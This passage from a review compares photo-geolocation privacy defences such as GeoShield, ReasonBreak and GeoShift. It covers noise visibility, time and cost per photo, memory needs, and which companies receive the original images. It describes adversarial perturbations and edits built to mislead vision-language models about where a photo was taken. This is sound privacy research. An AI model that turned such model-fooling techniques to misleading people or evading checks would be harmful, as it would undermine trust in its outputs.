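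Researchers disagree about whether people notice the noise. Zhang and colleagues call it largely imperceptible at 8/255 and 16/255, apart from faint blocks in images made by AnyAttack and M-Attack, which stretch low-resolution noise over a large photo. Liu and colleagues reject 16/255 as too damaging, and Zhu and colleagues find that M-Attack and SSA-CWA visibly degrade the picture. The Fudan group see artefacts in the backgrounds of photos with pixel noise. Noise shows most in smooth areas such as sky.

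Three expert raters gave the Fudan group's perturbation more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and for similarity to the original. The group also reports a PSNR up to 54.85% higher than a rival's, which is hard to reconcile with noise of 8/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, and a 54.85% improvement on that would be 46.6 dB, a typical error of about one step out of 255. Stable Diffusion usually introduces more error than that just by encoding and decoding a photo. Something besides noise at 8/255 must have degraded the rival's image, perhaps resizing or a larger noise limit.

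### Time and money

Zhang and colleagues timed three methods on the roughly 500 DoxBench photos. M-Attack took 43 minutes 30 seconds, ReasonBreak 5 minutes 20 seconds and AnyAttack 2 minutes 30 seconds. The table converts these to seconds per photo and adds timings from other groups, who used different equipment.

| Method | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.3 |
| ReasonBreak | 0.6 |
| M-Attack, 50 rounds | 5.2 |
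| M-Attack, 200 rounds | 16.9 |
| GeoShield | 38.0 |
| Diffusion perturbation | 122.2 |
| GeoShift, planned by Gemini-3-Flash | 36.3 |
| GeoShift, planned by Qwen-3-VL-30B | 54.8 |

AnyAttack and ReasonBreak are fast because they train a network once and then run it once per block or picture, while the other noise methods optimise each photo separately. ReasonBreak's time per photo probably leaves out part of the work, because it is only about a third of a second longer than AnyAttack's, which is too short for Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete three rounds of annotation.

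Memory also limits what a home computer can run. Zhang and colleagues say that ReasonBreak needs 24 GB of graphics memory, more than most consumer cards have. The diffusion perturbation needs only 2.7 GB but takes two minutes per photo. At that rate, an album of 500 photos would take 17 hours, compared with about 5 for GeoShift if it processed them one at a time.

GeoShift costs 6.5 US cents per photo with Gemini-3-Flash as the planner. With Qwen as the planner, it costs 3.2 cents, all of which pays for the image editor. GeoTrace, the attack it defends against, costs 12 to 17 cents.

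### Who sees the unprotected photo

As tested, GeoShield sends the original photo to OpenAI, and ReasonBreak sends it to Google. GeoShift discloses more, because its planning prompt also contains the true location. GeoSTA gives its helper the true country and, if the first sentence fails, queries the model it is meant to mislead. The diffusion perturbation needs only GeoCLIP and Stable Diffusion, which both run on the user's machine.

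How much this matters depends on whom the user wants to hide from. A stalker can't see what someone sends to OpenAI or Google, but a person who distrusts those companies gets no protection from them by sending them the original. If a social platform protects photos on upload, as the Fudan group envisages, it holds the originals anyway, but passing them on would still give them to another company.

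The best evidence on local models comes from GeoShift, in which Shi and colleagues compared Qwen-3-VL-30B, an open model they ran locally, with Gemini-3-Flash as the planner. When GPT-5-mini was the attacker, it placed 5.52% of the photos within 1 km with the Qwen planner and 2.48% with the Gemini planner. When Gemini-3-Flash was the attacker, the figures were 9.33% and 3.81%. The local planner thus allowed more than twice as many answers within 1 km, but still prevented about two thirds of them. It also degraded the photos more, with an average PSNR of 19.58 dB instead of 33.76 dB.

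The helper's task is easier in the noise methods. GeoShield needs a list of objects and a description without place names, which a much smaller model might manage, and removing the object boxes weakened it only a little. For ReasonBreak, Zhang and colleagues used an open model, QwenVL 2.5 72B, to annotate the training photos, so a local model can do the job. But they say another model of that size needs about 144 GB of memory, and they didn't measure how well ReasonBreak protects photos annotated by a smaller one.

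Even GeoShift's local version sends the photo to Google's image editor. Shi and colleagues propose using an open editor instead, which would keep everything on the user's device, but they have not tested one.
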